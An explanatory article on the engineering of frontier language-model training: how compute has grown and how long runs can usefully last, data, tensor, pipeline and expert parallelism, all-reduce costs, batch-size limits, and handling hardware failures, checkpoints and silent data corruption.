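The largest known runs are now above 10^26 FLOP, so it is useful to know what that number means in H100s. At 35 per cent utilisation, one H100-hour yields:

989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 3,600 = 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP

At 35 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would take about 80 million H100-hours, or 33 days on 100,000 H100s. It would take 56 million hours at 50 per cent utilisation and 94 million at 30 per cent. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would need about 7.8 million H100-hours at 35 per cent.

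Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If one run could use all of it at 35 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would take a little over two days, and Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 would take eleven. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest site of December 2025 could have done more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs in a month. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

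### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval: four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. The trend line for the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold. The increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is smaller, about 1,600-fold, partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, with eight times the training compute of Google's T5 from 2019.

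Growth in training compute has come from more chips, longer runs and faster chips. Epoch AI used leading models since 2018 to estimate how much each factor contributed, comparing the factors' logarithms because they multiply together.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
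| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured for total training compute over the period. The two differ because many models lack published figures for one or more of the three, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Utilisation has contributed little. It seems to have improved about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had data.

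The trend is less certain for the past year. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it, though Anthropic says that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP (discussed in backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026).

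One reason for a slowdown could be that developers need their chips for other work. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. By the formula above, that many H100s would need five and a half months. A pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would use about 800,000 H100s for months, and Josh You estimated that OpenAI had roughly 500,000 GPUs at the time. OpenAI also needs its GPUs to answer users' requests and run experiments.

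### How long a run can usefully last

Longer runs can't keep adding to the growth in training compute forever. Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and training methods improve during the run and a developer would do better to wait and start later.

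A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. Epoch AI assumes that better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Together, the same money achieves about 4.05 times as much each year. Suppose a developer has T years until a deadline and waits t years before starting. The result is proportional to:

4.05^t × (T − t)

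Waiting raises the first factor but shortens the run. Their product is largest when the remaining time, T − t, equals 1 ÷ ln(4.05), which is 0.715 years or 8.6 months and matches Epoch AI's central estimate. With 18 months to the deadline, for example, a developer who waited a little over nine months and then trained for 8.6 months would get about 43 per cent more out of the budget than one who started at once.

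The limit on run length depends most on how fast methods improve, which is also the hardest input to measure. Epoch AI estimates that they improve two- to sixfold a year. With the hardware rate unchanged, the limit is about twelve months at twofold and less than six at sixfold. The calculation also assumes that a developer can't adopt improvements once a run has begun. Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its main estimate because it thinks developers can add new chips during a run. It kept hardware progress in because a developer that buys chips today still gives up the chance to buy better ones later.

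On current trends, Epoch AI expects training times to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, either in one larger cluster or across several.

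## Dividing one model across thousands of GPUs

GPT-3 is far too big to train on a single chip, so many chips have to share the work. Its parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, but a common recipe for training uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for the 16-bit value used in the forward and backward passes, two for its gradient, four for a more precise 32-bit master copy that the optimiser updates, and eight for the optimiser's two running averages. For GPT-3, that comes to 2.8 terabytes. V100s came with 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so OpenAI would have needed at least 88 of the larger version to store this data, before counting the intermediate results of the forward pass.

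Engineers can divide the work in several ways, which differ in what each GPU stores, what it sends to the others and how often. Large runs use two or more of these methods at once.

### Copying the model: data parallelism

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and works on a different share of the batch. Each GPU runs the forward and backward passes on its own sequences to compute their gradient. The GPUs then perform an all-reduce, an operation that sums the gradients from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the result. Every copy applies the same summed gradient, so the copies stay identical. Li and colleagues described the version built into PyTorch, a widely used training library, in 2020.

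In data parallelism, the GPUs have to exchange gradients only once per step, however many mini-batches they process in that step, so it is the natural choice whenever a full copy of the model fits in each GPU's memory. It doesn't help when the model is too large to fit, because every GPU still has to hold a full copy.

### Sharding the training state: ZeRO and FSDP

Much of the data in those copies is redundant. Every GPU stores the same optimiser averages and uses them only once per step. In 2020, Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed ZeRO, which divides these averages among the GPUs. Each GPU updates only its own slice of the parameters and then sends the new values to the others.

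Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give the arithmetic for the software that Ai2 uses to train mixture-of-experts models. Ai2 keeps gradients in 32-bit numbers, so its training state takes 18 bytes per parameter instead of 16. The master copy and the averages account for 12 of the 18, and splitting them across D GPUs gives:

bytes per parameter on each GPU = 6 + 12 ÷ D

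With eight GPUs, this is 7.5 bytes per parameter. It can never fall below six, and at six bytes GPT-3 still takes more than a terabyte.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which PyTorch's developers described in 2023, also splits the parameters and gradients. Each GPU permanently stores only its share of the 18 bytes per parameter. Before it runs a layer, it collects the rest of that layer's parameters from the other GPUs, and it deletes them afterwards. Across 1,000 GPUs, GPT-3's training state would shrink to about three gigabytes per GPU. In the form that saves the most memory, however, every GPU gathers all 350 gigabytes of parameters twice per mini-batch, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. A 400-gigabit network connection carries 50 gigabytes a second, so these transfers would take about 14 seconds per mini-batch.

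Tao and colleagues compared the two approaches on a server with eight GPUs, using a model with 19 billion parameters, of which about 3.2 billion were active. They enlarged the batch from about 131,000 tokens to 4.2 million by running more mini-batches per step. Utilisation rose from 25 to 41 per cent with plain data parallelism, which spread its one exchange per step over more computation, but only from 26 to 30 per cent with FSDP. When they added experts to the model, plain data parallelism ran out of memory at 64 experts, while FSDP kept working at lower speed. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is what one would expect from the two designs. Ai2 still uses FSDP for its dense models, where every token uses all the parameters that FSDP moves.

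### Splitting each layer: tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides the tables of parameters inside a layer among GPUs. To multiply a token's list of numbers by a table with 12,288 columns, eight GPUs can each take 1,536 columns and compute an eighth of the output. Later calculations need the whole output, so the GPUs have to combine their partial results before continuing.

Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia published the standard form of tensor parallelism in 2019 with their software Megatron-LM. It requires the GPUs to exchange data twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. For GPT-3's 96 layers, that would be 384 exchanges per mini-batch, and the GPUs have little else to do during most of them. Tensor parallelism therefore suits small groups of GPUs with very fast links, usually those inside one server. It works well within such a group because it divides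 both the memory and the arithmetic, and every GPU works on every token.

### Splitting between layers: pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs. The first group of GPUs, or stage, runs the first few layers and sends their output to the second stage, and so on to the end of the model. The backward pass goes through the stages in reverse order. Huang et al. (GPipe) and Narayanan et al. (PipeDream) published early versions in 2019.

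Pipeline parallelism sends only the layers' outputs between stages. For one GPT-3 sequence, a layer's output is 2,048 lists of 12,288 numbers, or about 50 megabytes, whereas the layer's parameters take 3.6 gigabytes. Pipeline parallelism can therefore run over the slower links between servers.

Its weakness is idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first mini-batch reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. With S stages and M mini-batches, a pass takes M + S − 1 time slots, and each stage is busy for M of them:

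share of time busy = M ÷ (M + S − 1)

With 20 mini-batches, the GPUs in a four-stage pipeline are busy 87 per cent of the time, but those in a 16-stage pipeline are busy only 57 per cent of the time. Cutting the batch into more mini-batches helps until they become too small for a GPU to process efficiently. Engineers can also give each GPU several small groups of consecutive layers from different parts of the model, which shortens the wait at the start.

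### Distributing the experts: expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by expert parallelism, in which each GPU stores only some of a layer's experts. Once the routing calculation has chosen the experts for a token, the software sends that token's list of numbers to the GPUs that store those experts, and those GPUs send back their results to be combined. Lepikhin and colleagues at Google developed the method in a system called GShard.

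Every mixture-of-experts layer generates this traffic in the forward and backward passes of every mini-batch, so it needs fast links too. Spreading the experts across GPUs is worthwhile when a model has many experts and each token uses few of them. In Ai2's tests, spreading them over a server's eight GPUs kept utilisation at 42 to 44 per cent, even as the total number of parameters grew tenfold to 47 billion.

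### One synchronous step

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 with both tensor and pipeline parallelism, splitting the model within each matrix multiplication and across layers. They did not publish how many GPUs each split used. In a hypothetical arrangement that would fit on 32-gigabyte V100s, each copy of the model would occupy 16 servers with eight GPUs each. Every server would hold six layers, and every GPU would hold an eighth of each weight matrix in those layers. Each GPU would therefore store 1.37 billion parameters, or 22 gigabytes of training state. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have room for 78 such copies.

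At the start of a step, the software gives each copy of the model 20 different sequences, about 41,000 of the batch's 3.2 million tokens. The first server runs one sequence through the first six layers, while its eight GPUs exchange partial results inside each layer. It sends the output to the second server and starts on the next sequence. After the last server calculates the loss, the backward pass runs through the servers in reverse order. Each GPU adds up the gradients from all 20 sequences for the parameters it stores.

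No GPU can update its parameters yet, because its gradient reflects only 20 of the roughly 1,560 sequences in the batch. Each GPU has 77 counterparts, one in every other copy of the model, that hold the same slice. These 78 GPUs combine their gradients in an all-reduce, and 127 other groups of 78 do the same for the remaining slices. Every GPU then applies the optimiser's rule to its slice, which makes all the copies identical again, and the next step can begin. This is called synchronous training because no machine continues until the gradients from all of them are in.

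### What an all-reduce costs

In a ring all-reduce, which Patarasuk and Yuan analysed in 2009, the machines add up their gradients by each sending data only to the next machine in a circle. This divides the work equally, whereas adding the gradients on one machine would require it to receive every other machine's gradient and send the result back to each.

In an example with four machines, A to D, each machine holds a gradient of four numbers. The gradients are (1, 2, 3, 4) on A, (2, 3, 1, 5) on B, (3, 1, 2, 2) on C and (4, 1, 2, 1) on D, which sum to (10, 7, 8, 12). In the first round, A sends its first number to B, B its second to C, C its third to D and D its fourth to A. Each receiver adds the arriving number to its own number in the same position. In each of the next two rounds, every machine sends the number it has just updated to the next machine, which adds it in the same way.

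| Machine | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Finished total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 7, 5 | 1, 7, 7, 5 | second number, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 1, 5 | 3, 3, 1, 5 | 3, 3, 1, 10 | 3, 3, 8, 10 | third number, 8 |
| C | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 4, 2, 2 | 6, 4, 2, 2 | 6, 4, 2, 12 | fourth number, 12 |
| D | 4, 1, 2, 1 | 4, 1, 4, 1 | 4, 5, 4, 1 | 10, 5, 4, 1 | first number, 10 |

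After three rounds, called the reduce-scatter, each machine holds one finished total. In three more rounds, called the all-gather, the machines pass these totals around the circle until each machine has all four.

Each machine sent a quarter of the gradient six times, or 1.5 times the gradient's size. With n machines, there are n − 1 rounds in each half, and every message is 1/n of the gradient:

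data sent by each machine = 2 × (n − 1) ÷ n × size of the gradient

For 1,000 machines the factor is 1.998. Adding machines hardly changes how much data each one sends, so data parallelism can extend to very large clusters. But the number of rounds grows, and each round adds the delay of one trip across the network.

### GPT-3's seconds per step

OpenAI has not published how long a training step took, but we can make a rough estimate from the numbers given earlier. If the run's roughly 94,000 steps took 14.8 days, or 1.28 million seconds, each step lasted about 14 seconds on average. The 14.8-day figure is based on an assumed 10,000 GPUs. On 1,000 GPUs, each step would have taken over two minutes.

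In the hypothetical arrangement, each GPU holds 2.7 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes per parameter and sends 5.4 gigabytes during the all-reduce. If the eight GPUs in a server shared one 400-gigabit connection, the exchange would take 0.9 seconds, about 6 per cent of the step. A server that had to exchange the whole model's gradient would send nearly 700 gigabytes, taking 14 seconds, as long as the step. Splitting the model therefore reduces each server's network traffic as well as its memory use.

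### Fast links and slow links

Clusters have tiers of links because the fastest connections work only over short distances and between a limited number of chips. In the cluster Ai2 used for its main tests, NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, joins the eight GPUs in each server, and a network called InfiniBand connects the servers. Some newer systems extend NVLink to 72 GPUs.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the network on which Meta trained its Llama 4 models. Data moves about eight times more slowly between servers than inside one. Delays grow with distance, as signals pass through more switches and longer cables. Compared with GPUs in the same rack, the delay is seven times as long between racks, 15 times between zones of a building and 30 times between buildings. The GPUs could use 2.8 times the capacity of the links between zones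 and between buildings, compared with seven times in the network for Llama 3.

Engineers put the most frequent exchanges on the fastest links. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, shows how much this matters by breaking down the traffic in one pipeline stage of 1,024 GPUs from a Llama 405B training workload.

| Exchange | GPUs per group | Size of each exchange | Number of exchanges | Share of training time |
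|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, all-gather | 16 | 256 MB | about 524,000 | 18.0% |
| Tensor parallelism, reduce-scatter | 16 | 256 MB | about 524,000 | 15.6% |
| Data parallelism, all-gather | 64 | 2.6 GB | 16 | 0.17% |
| Data parallelism, reduce-scatter | 64 | 5.3 GB | 16 | 0.56% |

Tensor-parallel exchanges take up a third of the training time and data-parallel exchanges less than one per cent, although each data-parallel exchange is ten to twenty times larger. A slower network between the copies of a model would therefore slow training only slightly, while a slower link inside a tensor-parallel group would hold up the whole run. For a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, the same paper reports that exchanges within expert groups take about 52 per cent of training time and the gradient exchange across all 1,024 GPUs takes 0.4 per cent.

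The software also has to place neighbouring parts of the model on neighbouring machines. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) presents a scheduler that does this and reports that it sped up a production run on more than 9,600 GPUs by 10.6 per cent.

### How current runs combine the methods

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team trained the Swiss model Apertus-70B on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips, four to a server. The team fixed tensor parallelism at four to keep its constant traffic within a server. They used pipeline parallelism to make the model fit and data parallelism to fill the rest of the machine, adjusting both for each phase of training. For long texts they added context parallelism, which splits the sequence across GPUs.

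Solar Open was trained with parameter sharding instead of a pipeline. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on the training cluster, the run used 60 servers with eight GPUs each. The GPUs within each server shared the work by tensor parallelism. Each group of ten servers sharded the parameters across its members, and the six groups ran as data-parallel copies.

Meta uses the same hybrid of sharding and copying at a much larger scale, with groups of about 4,000 GPUs that exchange gradients once per step. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have room for about 25 groups. One reason for the design is that a hardware failure stops only one group. For all-reduce within a group, Meta's engineers replaced ring algorithms with ones in which the amount of data each GPU holds doubles every round, so gathering data from 4,096 GPUs takes 12 rounds instead of 4,095. They kept the ring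 between groups because each GPU then sends to only one neighbour at a time, which makes congestion on the shared long-distance links less likely. Si and colleagues report that their communication software as a whole shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12 per cent compared with Nvidia's standard library.

For mixture-of-experts models, Ai2 combines expert, pipeline and data parallelism with a sharded optimiser. To train a 296-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs, it divided the layers into four stages of 128 GPUs. Each stage held 16 copies of its layers, and each copy spread its experts over the eight GPUs of one server. Ai2 left out tensor parallelism because every expert fitted on one GPU and the extra traffic would have competed for the same fast links. Utilisation was 34 per cent, and would probably be lower in a real run because Ai2 assigned tokens to experts at random in this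 test, which spreads the work more evenly than a trained model does.

### Waiting for the slowest machine

Every GPU waits for the all-reduce, so one slow GPU, called a straggler, can delay the whole step. If one GPU out of 4,096 takes 10 per cent longer than the others, the step can take up to 10 per cent longer, which wastes as much computing power as removing about 370 GPUs.

Small, random delays have the same effect, and they become more likely as the cluster grows. If each GPU had a one in 10,000 chance of being delayed in any given step, a single GPU would rarely be late, but in a cluster of 10,000 at least one would be late in 63 per cent of steps.

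The Apertus team found many causes of uneven training speed. Other users of the supercomputer slowed down the shared storage that held the training text. A graphics driver feature that moved data between memories kept interrupting the processors. Some servers ran hotter than others or had mismatched drivers. Speed became steady after the team moved the text to faster storage and turned off the driver feature. The computing centre is now developing quick tests to check each server before a job starts, so that a slow one doesn't hold up thousands of others.

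Dividing the work unevenly also creates stragglers. The last stage of a pipeline also calculates the loss, so Ai2 sometimes gives it one fewer layer than the other stages. Experts are harder to balance, because how much each one is used depends on the model's routing. Developers add a penalty to the loss that is meant to spread the work evenly, but Tao and colleagues found in one run that the model had learned to reduce the penalty while the imbalance grew.

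### Why larger batches stop helping

The Apertus team measured how well the run used additional GPUs by keeping the batch at 16.8 million tokens and adding GPUs. The smallest number with enough memory for the test was 32, according to *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report. At 4,096 GPUs, 128 times as many, efficiency was 80 per cent, so training ran about 102 times as fast. Each GPU processed 723 tokens per second, so each step took 5.7 seconds.

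This efficiency is relative to a small run. Measured against the chips' rated speed, Apertus achieved only about 30 per cent. Getting to 80 per cent took a good deal of work. Coles and colleagues sped up the software by merging many small exchanges, each with its own fixed delay, into fewer, larger ones.

As with Llama 3, spreading a fixed batch over more GPUs leaves each GPU less to compute between exchanges. The batch of 16.8 million tokens contained 4,096 sequences, one for each GPU. On 100,000 GPUs, each copy of a model spread over 128 GPUs would get only about five sequences per step, and a 16-stage pipeline would be busy a quarter of the time. A larger batch would fix this, but it would be worthwhile only if the additional tokens still improved the model.

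Up to a point, they do, because a less noisy gradient lets the optimiser take a longer step. McCandlish and colleagues worked out in 2018 how far this goes, and Tao and colleagues give a simplified version for the most basic optimiser. The best possible progress in one step is proportional to:

1 ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale is a batch size that depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ from one another. When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. When it is much larger, doubling it achieves almost nothing, because the length of the step is then limited by how quickly the loss curves. The formula also gives the number of steps and tokens needed to reach the same loss, here as multiples of the smallest possible number of each:

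| Batch size ÷ noise scale | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from the noise scale to four times the noise scale cuts the number of steps by 38 per cent, but the run then needs two and a half times as many tokens and operations. A developer in a hurry might accept some of the extra computation. Past a certain batch size, adding hardware no longer makes the run noticeably shorter, because the steps still have to happen one after another.

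OpenAI used a measurement of this kind to choose GPT-3's batch sizes, but it may not be reliable for language models. In 2025, Merrill and colleagues tested the limit directly by restarting training from the same saved model with different batch sizes and looking for the largest batch that did as well as the smaller ones after the same number of tokens. According to Tao and colleagues, the estimates based on noise were too low, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The useful batch size started small, grew quickly and then levelled off during training. Ai2 therefore enlarges the batch as a run goes on. In one run of about two trillion tokens, it went from roughly one million tokens per step to 25 million.

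The limit is less of a problem for larger models. A model with more active parameters needs more arithmetic for each token, so the same batch keeps more GPUs busy. Developers can therefore use a bigger cluster to train a bigger model, even when it would not train the same model much faster. They can also let groups of machines work separately for many steps and synchronise only periodically, which reduces the traffic between groups but changes how the model learns.

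## Keeping a run going when hardware fails

One broken GPU stops a whole synchronous run. In the hypothetical arrangement for GPT-3, its 77 counterparts would wait for the missing gradient, and the rest of the cluster would wait for them. The other copies of the model would still be intact, but Nvidia's standard communication software fixes the list of participating GPUs when a job starts and can't drop one partway. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe the usual remedy, restarting the run, in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The operators replace the broken machine, reconnect the GPUs and load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, onto all of them. The cluster then repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint.

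### How often machines fail

If machines fail independently, the average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one machine divided by the number of machines. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. If all 16,384 GPUs were running throughout, that is one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU, with its share of the server, network and software, would run for almost six years between unexpected interruptions.

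The rate per chip was similar for BLOOM, a 2022 model about the size of GPT-3. Its developers had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). That is one GPU failure per 32,000 to 65,000 GPU-hours, not counting failures from other causes.

The expected number of failures therefore depends mostly on a run's GPU-hours. At Llama 3's rate of interruptions per GPU-hour, GPT-3's 3.55 million GPU-hours would have included roughly 70 interruptions on either 1,000 or 10,000 GPUs. With 10,000 GPUs, the interruptions would have come ten times as often, and each would have left ten times as many GPUs idle.

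Salpekar and colleagues also report on a later Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, down from about 3.8 for Llama 3, but it used twice as many servers, so it was still interrupted once every 2.6 hours.

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 GPUs | Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU processor | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
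| GPU memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices attached to the server, such as drives | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Wrong results without an error message | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Other | 72 (17%) | 188 (28%) |

Meta's Llama 3 paper attributes 30.1 per cent of interruptions to faulty GPUs and 58.7 per cent to all GPU problems, but the counts in the same table, which total 419, give 35 and 64 per cent. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the later fall in GPU faults to fixes for particular failures and quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Attached devices became a major cause of interruptions partly because of a firmware bug in the solid-state drives.

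### How often to save

A checkpoint holds the full-precision copy of the parameters, the optimiser's two averages and the run's position in the training text. At 12 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's would be 2.1 terabytes. *From Detection to Recovery* reports a similar ratio for Solar Open, which has 102 billion parameters and produced checkpoints of about 1.3 terabytes each.

Frequent saves take time away from training, while rare saves mean more work to repeat after a failure. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, express the trade-off as a sum:

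share of time lost ≈ save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)

The 2 is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

best interval ≈ √(2 × save time × time between failures)

Young's 1974 rule, cited in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), estimates the best interval between checkpoints as the square root of twice the save time multiplied by the average time between failures. Llama 3's training run averaged 186 minutes between unexpected interruptions. If each save had stopped training for one minute, the best interval would have been √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work would each have taken 5.2 per cent of the time, 10.4 per cent in all.

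Restarting also takes time, but that doesn't affect the best interval between saves, because a restart takes equally long however often the software saves. The table applies Llama 3's failure rate to other cluster sizes, assuming each save takes one minute and each restart takes ten.

| GPUs | Time between interruptions | Best interval between saves | Lost to saves and repeated work | Lost to restarts |
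|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 hours | 78 minutes | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 5.1 hours | 25 minutes | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | about 26% | about 33% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a steady failure rate and assumes that saves and restarts are short compared with the time between failures. Real machines often fail more when they are new, in which case the best interval between saves lengthens as the run goes on. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues still consider evenly spaced saves good enough in many cases.

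Moderately missing the best interval wastes little extra time. Saving half as often as the rule recommends raises the time lost by only a quarter, from 10.4 to 13 per cent in the Llama 3 example. Solar Open's developers trained on 480 GPUs, had 56 hours between failures and needed about 18 seconds per save. The best interval was 45 minutes, but they saved every 134 minutes and lost about 2.2 per cent of their time instead of 1.3 per cent. The developers of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, derived the same rule in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) and saved every 48 minutes.

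### How large runs lose less

Useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time for Meta's Llama 3, and 95 to 97 per cent for its later job on 32,000 GPUs. Both figures are higher than you would expect from the table, mainly because saves and restarts can be much faster than the times used there.

During a save, training only has to stop while the GPUs copy their data. The software can then write the copy to permanent storage in the background, which may take minutes. The smallest possible loss is √(2 × pause ÷ time between failures), so cutting the pause from 60 seconds to 10 would lower the loss from 10.4 to 4.2 per cent in the Llama 3 example.

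In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe software that saves a run's state after every training step, so there is almost no work to repeat after a failure. ByteDance is the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Each GPU copies its state into its server's ordinary memory and sends a second copy to a server that is unlikely to fail or leave the job at the same time. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, each save paused training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the standard method, and saving at every step slowed the run by less than 0.9 per cent.

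ByteDance also keeps spare machines ready, with software already loaded and tested. Wan and colleagues keep enough spares to cover simultaneous failures 99 per cent of the time, which comes to four for 1,024 machines. When the monitoring software can't identify the faulty machine, it removes the whole group of about eight that seems to contain it, although usually only one or two are faulty. With these methods, ByteDance reached up to 97 per cent productive time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs.

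Restarting becomes a bigger problem at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. A full restart took up to ten minutes. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, leaving eight productive minutes out of 18, or 44 per cent. The true share would be lower, because this calculation leaves out work that has to be repeated after a failure.

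They split 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each training its own copy of the model, and wrote an all-reduce that can drop a failed group and take it back later, so the healthy groups can carry on. A returning group fetches the current parameters and optimiser state from a healthy group while the others train the next step. It then adds a gradient of zeros to that step's sum and receives the same total as the other groups, so all the copies are identical again. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) makes the groups even less dependent on each other, so healthy groups don't have to wait for a broken one at all.

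In a test in which Meta's engineers shut down one group, the whole cluster stood still for about three minutes instead of ten. For the other seven minutes of the repair, 11 of the 12 groups would keep working:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80 per cent

The 80 per cent figure was calculated from one short test and depends on the estimate of a failure every 18 minutes. At Llama 3's failure rate there would be one every 30 minutes, and at the 32,000-GPU job's rate there would be one every 50. With a failure every 50 minutes, ordinary restarts would already keep 80 per cent of the time productive, and the new method would raise that to about 93 per cent. To check whether missing groups harm the model, the engineers trained small models on 256 GPUs. The loss fluctuated more after failures but ended up about the same.

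### Slow machines and hangs

Some faults don't stop the run, or stop it without an error message. When one machine is slow, the logs show longer steps on every GPU, so they don't identify the slow one. Meta's engineers find it by measuring how long each GPU spends in the shared exchanges. The slow one spends the least time there because it arrives last, while the others wait for it.

Ordinary health checks often miss slow machines because they test for correct results, not speed. *GUARD*, a monitoring system for training clusters, therefore tracks speed during training and tests servers between jobs. Solar Open's operators had no record of the speed of each step, so they noticed slow servers only by comparing sessions. They took servers out of use for slowness as well as outright failure, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these removals.

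*From Detection to Recovery* cites two studies of the problem. Wu and colleagues found that slow machines affected 59 per cent of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 35 per cent on average. Lin and colleagues found that such delays wasted 10.4 per cent of all GPU-hours, mostly because the software had divided the work unevenly.

In a hang, the job stops making progress but doesn't crash. No new log entries appear, and the communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before timing out. Hangs made up a tenth of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months. After ten minutes without network traffic, ByteDance's software compares what the training programs on each machine are doing and removes the group that differs from the majority. Meta uses a similar tool, which identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 failures that engineers caused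 deliberately.

### Loss spikes and silent data corruption

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, often with a jump in the size of the gradient. It can come from bad text in the batch, a bug, a learning rate that is too high or a faulty chip. ByteDance's software raises an alarm when either number rises fivefold or when the loss becomes "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. Engineers may skip the batch, lower the learning rate, undo a recent code change or return to an earlier checkpoint. Meta saw few spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to step in to correct one.

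The hardest cause to find is silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs that ByteDance's engineers started from the same checkpoint. Several had loss spikes at different steps, and others had none. The engineers suspected the hardware because a software bug would usually appear at the same point each time. Engineers who don't suspect the hardware often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug that doesn't exist, according to Zheng, Wang and colleagues.

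Many cases of silent data corruption never show in the loss. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, only three of which had caused a visible failure. At that rate, a run on 16,384 GPUs would have one incident about every five days, or about 11 over Llama 3's 54 days. Meta recorded six, but its hardware may have differed, or it may have missed some. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Google's Gemini models estimated one incident every one to two weeks.

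Calculation errors can do lasting damage to a model without causing an obvious jump in the loss. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted calculations while training two models of about 130 million parameters. Errors in the numbers that attention uses to compare tokens barely moved the loss at first but left the largest lasting change. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger spikes that faded. Nobody has shown that the same holds for models a thousand times larger.

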